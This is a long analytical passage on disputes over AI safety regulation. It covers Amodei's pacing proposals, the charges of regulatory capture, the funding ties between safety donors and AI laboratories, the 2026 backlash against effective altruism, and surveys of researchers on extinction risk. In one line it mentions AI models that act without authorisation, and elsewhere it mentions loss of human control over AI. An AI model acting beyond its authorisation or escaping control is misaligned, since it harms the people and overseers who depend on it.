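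Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators, such as the testing nonprofit METR, the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law stood in the way. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

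Sacks replied the next day in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces at length. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying they needed nobody's permission because they had a duopoly at the frontier. If they insisted on their preferred rules first, he said, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on 30 November with five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, accept embedded evaluators, obey a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pace the development of their most capable models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that the government could block a model's release or even its use inside the company that made it.

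#### The antitrust waiver

The request for help with antitrust law is the part that would most clearly benefit established companies. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the limits could cover computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A court could see such limits as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. If the court decided that this was the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification would probably not make the agreement legal.

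The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains why the companies might like an agreement to slow down together. They spend enormous sums on training because each is afraid of being overtaken. Under an agreement, they could all spend less without falling behind. An exemption for start-ups wouldn't remove these savings, because they come from limits on the large companies. Amodei presents the agreement as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

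Still, a company could ask for this waiver out of either fear or greed. A company that slows down alone falls behind and may not reduce the danger, because its rivals carry on. Sacks's advice to just go ahead doesn't solve that problem. Holland & Knight suggest a legally safer arrangement, in which companies fund safety research together and set their own schedules, but each company would still face the same pressure to race.

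Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January on its own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so waiting could put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. The delay is some evidence against the view that Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals had to, although outsiders cannot know how firm the November date was.

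#### Evaluators and liability

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sinha objects that a bank examiner works for the supervisor, whereas an AI company would invite and contract with its own evaluator. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", a charge that would need to be checked against funding and staffing records. If Sinha's objection is right, the remedy is for a public agency to choose and pay the evaluators, which would keep the inspections but remove the company's control over them.

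Evaluation could also be a large fixed cost. The American Conservative says Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is correct and a law made such spending standard, very few new companies could afford to compete at the frontier.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts audits with product liability, which Amodei's first essay does not mention. Audits are a fixed cost, while liability grows with the harm a product causes, so it would cost Anthropic more than it would cost a start-up. The same reasoning applies to the last row of the table. But Amodei didn't ask for immunity from lawsuits in that essay, and his failure to mention liability is weak evidence that he wants immunity. Sinha adds that liability applies only after the harm. A court can order a company to pay for a broken database, but no company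 could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei describes.

#### Parts that would hurt the leader

The speed limit may work against Anthropic. The company now waits 14 days before it lets a new model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. He says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If the legal rule also applied only to models that advance the frontier, the leading company could lose most of its lead while it waited.

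Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes broad preemption of state laws. A company that wanted federal rules mainly to protect itself would probably want them to override stricter state laws.

Amodei's position on China is more convenient for Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China and measures against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. These policies would weaken cheap Chinese models such as DeepSeek, which compete directly with Anthropic's. The policies also follow from his stated fear of authoritarian states with powerful AI, so commercial interest and that fear both lead to the same position.

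Some people who want strict regulation are also suspicious of Amodei, but for the opposite reason. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* warns that oversight run by the companies could pre-empt government regulation just as pressure for it was growing in Congress and the states. This criticism applies better to voluntary standards and evaluators chosen by the companies than to the November proposal, which would let the government block models.

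### Exemptions for small firms

The usual answer to the capture claim is that the rules would apply only to the largest developers. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should reduce the hurdles for small companies away from the frontier. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such laws should regulate large companies rather than particular models or uses. They say that a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model can quickly become outdated, and that rules on the use of AI can burden everyone who adopts it.

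The simple fixed-cost argument doesn't hold under an exemption of this kind. In the table, the small company keeps its whole profit and only the large one pays. Townhall predicts that if Congress based approval on a model's size, Anthropic would "clear the threshold" and start-ups would not. But start-ups below the threshold would be exempt, and the threshold that OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023 would also have exempted them.

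The exemption works less well for a company that wants to challenge the leaders. A new laboratory might have to train a very large model before it had many customers, and so cross a computing-power threshold while its revenue was still small. A revenue threshold would exempt that laboratory, but also a small company with a dangerous model. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes a different objection in Freedom Bunker's report on the second essay. He says that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and "close the club" behind them. Hearings and public drafts would help show whether that was happening.

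### Who gains from the accusation

Several accusers would gain from light regulation. Andreessen invests in AI companies, Le Pogam runs one, and LeCun worked for a company that gave away its models. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser. Sinha reports that in August 2026 the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump and stopped the proposed self-regulatory body by arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. If he's right, three large companies used the capture argument to defeat a rule they disliked. Nvidia sells the chips laboratories use for training, so it would have an obvious reason to oppose a slowdown.

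Stigler's reasoning also applies to opponents of regulation, since an industry that profits from the absence of a rule will work to prevent it. These opponents have organised to spread the accusation. Their interests don't make it wrong, but since both sides stand to profit, listing who profits can't settle whether it is true.

Sinha's other objection to the capture theory is that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and "one does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing you". The blacklisting suggests that Anthropic's influence in Washington has limits, but it doesn't rule out capture elsewhere in government, because the Pentagon would not necessarily run a civilian AI regulator.

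### Danger as advertising

A company can profit from a warning even if no law follows. If it says that its model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a bank, it is also telling buyers that the model is very good at biology or software. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei repeatedly compared future AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that could just as well be used to advertise it. Quartz said the essay read partly as "a positioning statement".

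Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 over fears of fake news, impersonation and spam. Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) observes that the model looks primitive today and did not destroy civilisation. But OpenAI had feared misuse rather than the end of civilisation, and it had no commercial product to promote then. The case is a good reason to ask for evidence behind new warnings, but it is little help in judging whether they increase sales.

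Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a better example. Members of this consortium use the company's Mythos model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that members get exclusive access to a model whose abilities, according to Anthropic, far exceed those of any public system. It also cites the argument, made in an April analysis, that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so a warning about the danger also promotes the product. However, members can check Anthropic's claim by running the model on their own systems, which would make exaggeration hard to keep up.

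There is little evidence that warnings attract investors. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, and Hot Air puts it at about $1.5 trillion when the company listed its shares in November. Amodei, the chief executive, issued prominent warnings throughout this period. But Dubach also reports that annualised revenue had grown roughly tenfold each year, to about $10 billion, and such growth would attract investors whatever Amodei wrote.

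Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of Amodei's second essay, according to a CNBC figure in the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). Investors had just learned that the next model would be late, so they may have welcomed the caution. The rise could also be unrelated to the essay, since the shares had been volatile in their first week of trading. An economist could learn more by comparing Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies on many days when executives issued warnings.

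Customers may respond to reliability more than to danger. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. Sacks agrees about the incentive but concludes that pacing is simply "good business", because the market already punishes models that act without authorisation. If he is right, a company known for uncontrollable products would lose buyers to one known for careful work.

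Public alarm can also produce laws that no AI company would choose. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by promoting a bill, written with Bernie Sanders, to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". In that essay, Amodei had called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

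## The claims that accelerationists are behind the framing

Some ethics researchers argue that AI safety advocacy, though it campaigns to slow AI down, serves the accelerationist goal of building it faster, because its followers advertise AI's power and helped pay for the companies that build it. Safety advocates make nearly the reverse accusation, that accelerationists promote hostility to safety groups in order to defeat all regulation. Writers often treat these accusations as one because both blame accelerationists for how people argue about AI. But they require different evidence. Grants and careers are relevant to the first, while the second depends on what lobbyists, investors and officials have been doing.

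### Shared premises

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna use "doomers" for people who expect AI to destroy humanity and "boosters" for people who expect it to solve humanity's problems. In a passage from *The AI Con* that Bender and colleagues quote, they call the groups "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups think AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will turn out well "if we play our cards right". In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said the two positions were the same, with "a different twist at the end". She considers doomerism another kind of hype about the technology's power.

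Hanna added that doomers and boosters are often the same people, or move in the same circles. Many alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems do what people intend) are employed by AI companies, so in her view they don't object to building the technology. The writer Molly White goes further in *Effective obfuscation*. She says that effective altruism and accelerationism both assume superhuman AI is coming soon, which leaves little room to discuss the harm AI does now, and that this is "no coincidence". That last remark is a claim about motive, which a shared assumption can't prove.

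People can also agree about how powerful a technology is and want opposite things done about it, as a general and a disarmament campaigner do with nuclear weapons. The coin comparison also doesn't fit every safety advocate, because someone who campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI must think that governments can prevent it. It is a much better fit for people who join an AI company because they expect somebody to build the technology regardless.

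In her 2022 WIRED article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Timnit Gebru argued that effective altruists treat artificial general intelligence as inevitable and so set out to build a good version, "a benevolent god rather than a devil". She said many of the same people were building large language models in a race to the bottom. She proposed that researchers instead work on systems with defined tasks that engineers can test, a proposal she and Torres later repeated. Her charge is easier to check than the argument from shared premises because it concerns who funded and staffed the companies.

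### What safety donors paid for

Some of the links are older than OpenAI. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to safety work, was also an early investor in DeepMind.

The best-documented case is a grant of $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research.

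The foundation was looking for industry organisations that employed top researchers, advanced the state of the art and were trying to build transformative AI. It thought such organisations would largely determine whether safety research became a respectable career. It expected that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Its published reasoning doesn't discuss whether the grant might bring that AI sooner.

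The OpenAI grant was eight times what the foundation gave Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute received $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. In a 2017 blog post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Benjamin Hoffman wrote that the OpenAI grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money wasn't meaningful to OpenAI, the company must have been getting something else, and that the obvious candidate was the foundation's endorsement of it as a safety venture.

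The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a good reason to doubt that the foundation could judge OpenAI impartially, but not a reason to think it wanted AI sooner.

In 2021 both Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Tallinn invested, as did Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent donor to effective altruism, invested about $500 million. As investors rather than grantmakers, they stood to profit if Anthropic grew, whatever they thought about the danger.

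Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do enormous good but could also destroy humanity unless somebody learned to control it.

### Whether they sped AI up

Some of the harshest judgements of this record come from effective altruists. In one of their debates about the OpenAI grant, a participant guessed that like-minded people working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, which he acknowledged was higher than most estimates he had heard. He thought the money had a tiny effect by comparison, and that most of these people would have worked there without the grant.

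Others disagreed about how much the grant mattered. One participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those made-up numbers, $30 million would give a laboratory with no other funds a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. But if the laboratory already had $300 million, the grant would only raise its chance from about 95% to about 96%. OpenAI's original backers had offered up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect depends on how much of that was available. A defender who seems to have been on the donors' side thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have gone to investors and set up its profit-making arm sooner. He hoped the donors had slowed things down.

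It's just as hard to tell what the board seat achieved. One participant recalled hearing that it had led to good changes, but that a nondisclosure agreement kept them secret, so outsiders can't check the claim. Another pointed to OpenAI's 2023 promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years. A sceptic replied that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, while the amount used for training AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total computing power grew at that rate, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the total after four years.

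Karnofsky has conceded part of the criticism. In a later interview he said that faster progress was bad, all else being equal, because it left less time to prepare, and that his foundation's actions had sometimes had unintended consequences. But he rejected the view that OpenAI was a negative force, and thought that whatever company might have replaced it would have cared less about the risks.

The record shows a plan to gain influence over companies that were advancing AI. The plan may well have advanced AI further, but the record doesn't show that this was the aim. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described an earlier disagreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had wanted to distribute AI broadly, while the foundation thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. A donor who only wanted faster progress would have had little reason to worry about sharing breakthroughs.

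Still, the donors could have foreseen the risk of acceleration, since they chose OpenAI partly because it was pushing the technology forward. They also wrote that they expected continued progress in AI to be good for society overall, which is close to the attitude Bender and Hanna describe. OpenAI's staff reviewed the donors' reasoning before it was published, so it is weaker evidence of intent than private letters from the time would be.

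### The backlash of September 2026

The accusation against accelerationists concerns the Trump administration's more recent attacks on effective altruism, which followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's essay on pacing AI. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini describes these attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation.

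In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving the attacks. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, and arguing that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation. All nine had been around for a long time, and all spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

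Johnston concluded that accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House and political operatives had produced or amplified much of the criticism. They included the following:

| Account or group | Link that Johnston or others report |
|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital firm that invests in AI and funds some of the political advocacy |
| Leading the Future | Political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
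| Innovation Council Action | Advocacy group that David Sacks endorsed; doesn't disclose its donors |
| Alliance for the Future | Group that opposes regulation; doesn't disclose its donors |
| *All-In* podcast | Sacks is a co-host |

Some of these groups almost certainly want to stop AI laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026) recall in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that when Leading the Future launched in 2025, Hashim described its aim as spending huge sums on politicians "to discourage AI regulation". But saying that these groups oppose all regulation is a slight exaggeration. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that a related group, Build American AI, campaigns for federal rules of the kind OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz prefer.

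Brockman's donations complicate any account that divides people into two camps. While Brockman, OpenAI's president, was funding a committee that fights AI laws, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was agreeing with Amodei that companies should pace their most advanced work. This supports Hanna's remark about people who move in the same circles. It also fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's leaders disagree or are hedging.

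### How much the post count can show

Johnston asked whether the backlash was honest scepticism or a coordinated campaign. His data are much better evidence of who took part than of which it was. He looked for accounts spreading the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of the criticism came from people with industry ties. He would need a random sample of posts critical of AI safety, including those by people with few followers, to estimate that share. He could then compare the number of readers reached by critics with and without industry ties.

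The spike after Coxon's resignation is weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September, and a story of that size leads many people to post at once, including safety advocates. Identical wording in posts that appeared minutes apart would be stronger evidence, and leaked instructions or payment records would be stronger still. Johnston's statement that some tabloid articles "look as if they may have been planted" is only a suspicion.

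Sorting thousands of posts by theme also takes a lot of judgement. A keyword search for "doomer cult" will find people who use the phrase as an insult along with people who quote it to object to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had similar trouble grading research papers, which are usually clearer than tweets. An independent reader could test Johnston's categories by sorting a few hundred of the posts without seeing his labels.

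Johnston has a side in this dispute, because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to take safety more seriously, and groups like his were among the targets of the backlash. He acknowledges that many well-funded organisations are trying to spread warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism too. He also names prominent critics with no known industry ties, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and Jim Stewartson on the left. Stewartson dismisses the fears as industry hype, but ethics researchers have said the same since at least 2023, so payment isn't needed to explain his view.

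Hidden donors make the links harder to interpret. Nobody outside Innovation Council Action can say how much of its money, if any, comes from AI companies. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group almost three months after its launch in March 2026, and one of its videos had 15 views. The safety side has secret donors too. According to Transformer, Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards and whose only publicly known donor is Anthropic, passed money from anonymous donors to its election committees. Both sides can fairly be criticized for secrecy, but secrecy isn't evidence of which one is coordinating a campaign.

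The opponents of regulation weren't fully united either. Transformer cites a report that the White House was unhappy with Leading the Future, which supported Democrats as well as Republicans, and says Innovation Council Action was meant to solve this problem. Rival groups can still spread the same message, and may do so without anyone directing them because they want the same result.

### Who divided safety from ethics

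There is no good evidence that accelerationists created the division between safety and ethics, and the dates suggest they didn't. Ethics researchers had their own conferences by 2018. Gebru published her attack on effective altruism in 2022, and she and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors responded to the pause letter in March 2023. Marc Andreessen's essay on Baptists and bootleggers came out that June, and Leading the Future didn't exist until 2025. Ethics researchers also had their own reasons to object.

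There is less evidence that accelerationists exploit the division than that they attack safety groups. To exploit it, they would have to set one side against the other, for example by funding ethics researchers who criticise safety groups, or by quoting those researchers in Congress against a safety bill and then opposing the laws they want. Most of the attacks Johnston describes instead treat the two sides as one. An accelerationist who calls AI safety "woke", for example, is treating it as part of the same left-wing project as work on discrimination.

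Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) combines the two even more directly. The foundation, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, says some AI safety experts came from "counter-disinformation" and compares their rise with the growth of content moderation on social media. Misinformation is part of the AI ethics agenda, so readers who accept this argument have a reason to distrust both agendas.

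The attempt to block state AI laws doesn't separate the ethics and safety agendas either. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported in February that the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to ban such laws but had not yet succeeded. A general ban would override state laws from both agendas, so its supporters would have no need to turn ethics researchers against safety advocates.

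The liability argument comes closest to exploitation. Some accounts in Johnston's sample praise existing liability law as a substitute for regulation, whereas Lina Khan wants officials to enforce it and Congress to add new rules. An opponent of regulation could quote Khan's list of laws and leave out the rest of her proposal. Johnston's analysis shows that the argument circulated widely, but not that anyone borrowed it from Khan or the ethics researchers.

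## The case that the warnings are sincere and the two agendas compatible

In an October 2026 essay, Scott Alexander responds to the motive claim by citing the opinions of researchers outside the companies and what executives said before they had companies to promote. He also argues that frightening the public would be a foolish way to make money. The distraction claim needs a separate answer.

### Researchers outside the companies

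Alexander's main evidence is a December 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. AI Impacts, the Berkeley group behind the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it was the fourth such survey since 2016. Over half the respondents put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research given higher priority. SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says former researcher at big AI labs") that 1,489 people answered the extinction question, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%.

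The question covers extinction and also a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the median isn't an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. The figures also differ between surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a question with the same wording produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 round.

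AI Impacts received responses from 15% of the working email addresses it contacted in 2023 (2,778 of 18,459) and from only about a tenth in 2024. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how common the worry is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50%.

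The AI Impacts survey is less likely to have attracted only worried researchers, because its title mentions progress in AI and not danger. Even if researchers who saw a risk of at least 10% were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the half of respondents who saw that risk would represent a quarter of the mailing list, which is still several thousand researchers.

Alexander says most respondents were academics with no company ties. But company researchers publish at the same conferences, so separate figures for the two groups would better test his claim that they are equally worried.

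Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a post sponsored by an AI company, focuses on the spread of the 2024 answers. A quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more, which he takes to mean that the field "can't agree on anything". That is a problem for anyone who cites the survey as proof of danger, but Alexander's argument requires only that many people with no company to promote share the fear.

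Three scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the dangers of AI. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Unaffiliated researchers also support policies that would cost the companies money. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

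### What the executives said earlier

In October 2013, Dario Amodei debated superintelligence and strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He did not work in the technology industry at the time. By July 2017 he was at OpenAI, and he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which laboratories would neglect safety.

That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. The proposal resembles the one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so Amodei can't have come up with the idea of coordination to help Anthropic's share listing. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win, so Brockman, at least, didn't see the plan as a way to make money.

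Sam Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He asked governments to regulate it, but hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He probably counted himself among the good guys, since he was about to start a laboratory. The post is strong evidence that his fear came before OpenAI. It also shows that someone can sincerely fear AI and still want rules that favour some developers over others.

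### Whether a plot would make sense

Alexander calls the supposed plots "incredibly dumb". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point in milder terms. Tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products. By contrast, an AI company that talked up extinction to escape today's rules would be gambling, because frightened politicians would probably regulate more.

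American opinion polls suggest that many voters share the safety advocates' concerns. In Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the pollster David Shor reports that 64% of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Another poll in the post found nearly 80% in favour of slowing or stopping AI development.

A scheme can be real and still backfire, though. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former congressman Adam Kinzinger traces much of the backlash against data centres to the industry's own warnings. He also thinks Altman's predictions of mass job losses signalled to investors that they couldn't afford to miss the boom. If so, the warnings could have made sense for the company that issued them even if they were foolish for the industry, because that company got the investment while the public anger fell on every company that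 wanted to build a data centre.

Mowshowitz has a better argument. He says laboratories discourage employees from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by refusing permission, especially at Anthropic. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. It would be odd for a company that wanted to spread alarm to silence the employees most likely to spread it.

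One possible explanation is that Anthropic wants only its executives to speak publicly. Executives can attach a policy proposal to a warning, whereas a researcher may say something embarrassing. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, he added that the company had no plan yet.

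### People who gave up money or jobs

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had given them up and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He could profit from that holding if alarm raises the value of AI companies, but he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly.

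Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, since he could have waited two months to write it. It isn't evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

Others who left gave up less, or it is less clear what they gave up. The Free Press Journal notes that researchers who quit over safety, especially at Google, had usually worked at their companies for years and kept their vested shares. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, supported Coxon's warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*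 (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Critics often ask why people who believe such things keep working at AI companies. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that broadly agrees with Coxon, published interviews with 12 current and former laboratory staff, and some of the employees answered that question. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced it. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. As SMARTmania points out, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative.

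Safety advocates disagree about whether worried employees should stay at AI companies. Scott Alexander has argued against telling every worried employee and company to stop unilaterally, because he thinks this would weaken safety work inside the companies, which people will need if there is no global pause. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Because sincere people take both positions, staying at a company is weak evidence of insincerity.

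### Sincere warnings that also pay

A critic can accept all this evidence about individuals and still distrust the companies. The Contrarian grants that there are plenty of true believers, but argues that their fears became the industry's standard story because it is convenient. A company can publicise the sincere warnings that suit it and ignore the rest, without having to invent any.

Some effective altruists argue that investors and suppliers of computing power have so much leverage over frontier developers that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. If so, the founders' beliefs would have little influence on which laws their companies supported. *What just happened?*, an essay from within the safety community, criticises the community's members for almost never objecting when others misused their arguments.

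The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. This is a reason not to let suspicion of motives decide the matter. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers under pressure to launch overruled them. Price accuses *Nature*'s editors of attacking scientists' motives without the expertise to dismiss their concerns.

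Price used to help run a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has a stake in the subject too. His rule is a good answer to someone who would ignore the danger because companies profit from it. But it doesn't help a legislator choose between remedies, and a company could still use a real danger to argue for the remedy that suits it.

### Taking the distraction argument apart

Swoboda and colleagues state the distraction argument formally to test each step. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from present harms: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

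For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. For example, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They also doubt that companies consistently talk about the future. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google took the feature offline and its chief executive called the pictures "unacceptable".

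They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but concede there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias and toxic text from training data could help with present harms but do little to prevent extinction.

Risto Uuk, a member of the group, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The group's version of the argument also requires critics to prove a lot. A critic who claims only that a committee has limited time doesn't need to show that warnings increased investment. Where the paper finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused an effect, it may still have caused one.

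In a 2024 blog post, the philosopher David Thorstad treats distraction as a harm that advocacy itself can do. Companies can use talk of existential risk to look responsible, which reduces the pressure to fix the problems their products cause now. Political leaders can use it to cover their own inaction. If he is right, advocates should weigh these harms against the good they hope to do. Even a small amount of distraction would then matter, and the argument would be about how much there is.

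Steven Byrnes, who is very worried about extinction, doubts that critics who call extinction risk a distraction are really talking about scarce attention. Nobody says that discussing police incompetence distracts from police corruption. Newspapers have limited room for headlines, but coverage of both can grow at the expense of unrelated subjects. People do say that fighting drug cartels distracts from treating addiction, and Byrnes thinks this is because the two policies have supporters on opposing political sides. He suspects that the quarrel over AI is similar, because if governments act on extinction risk, people like Yudkowsky gain status and people like Timnit Gebru lose it, along with the other causes each of them supports.

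A reader objected that the police comparison looks different to someone who finds AI extinction absurd. Such a critic is like a reformer who wants to discuss police corruption but keeps getting asked whether demons have possessed the police. A reformer who calls the demons a distraction partly means that they don't exist. On this reading, the dispute is about whether the danger is real, and counting headlines won't resolve it.

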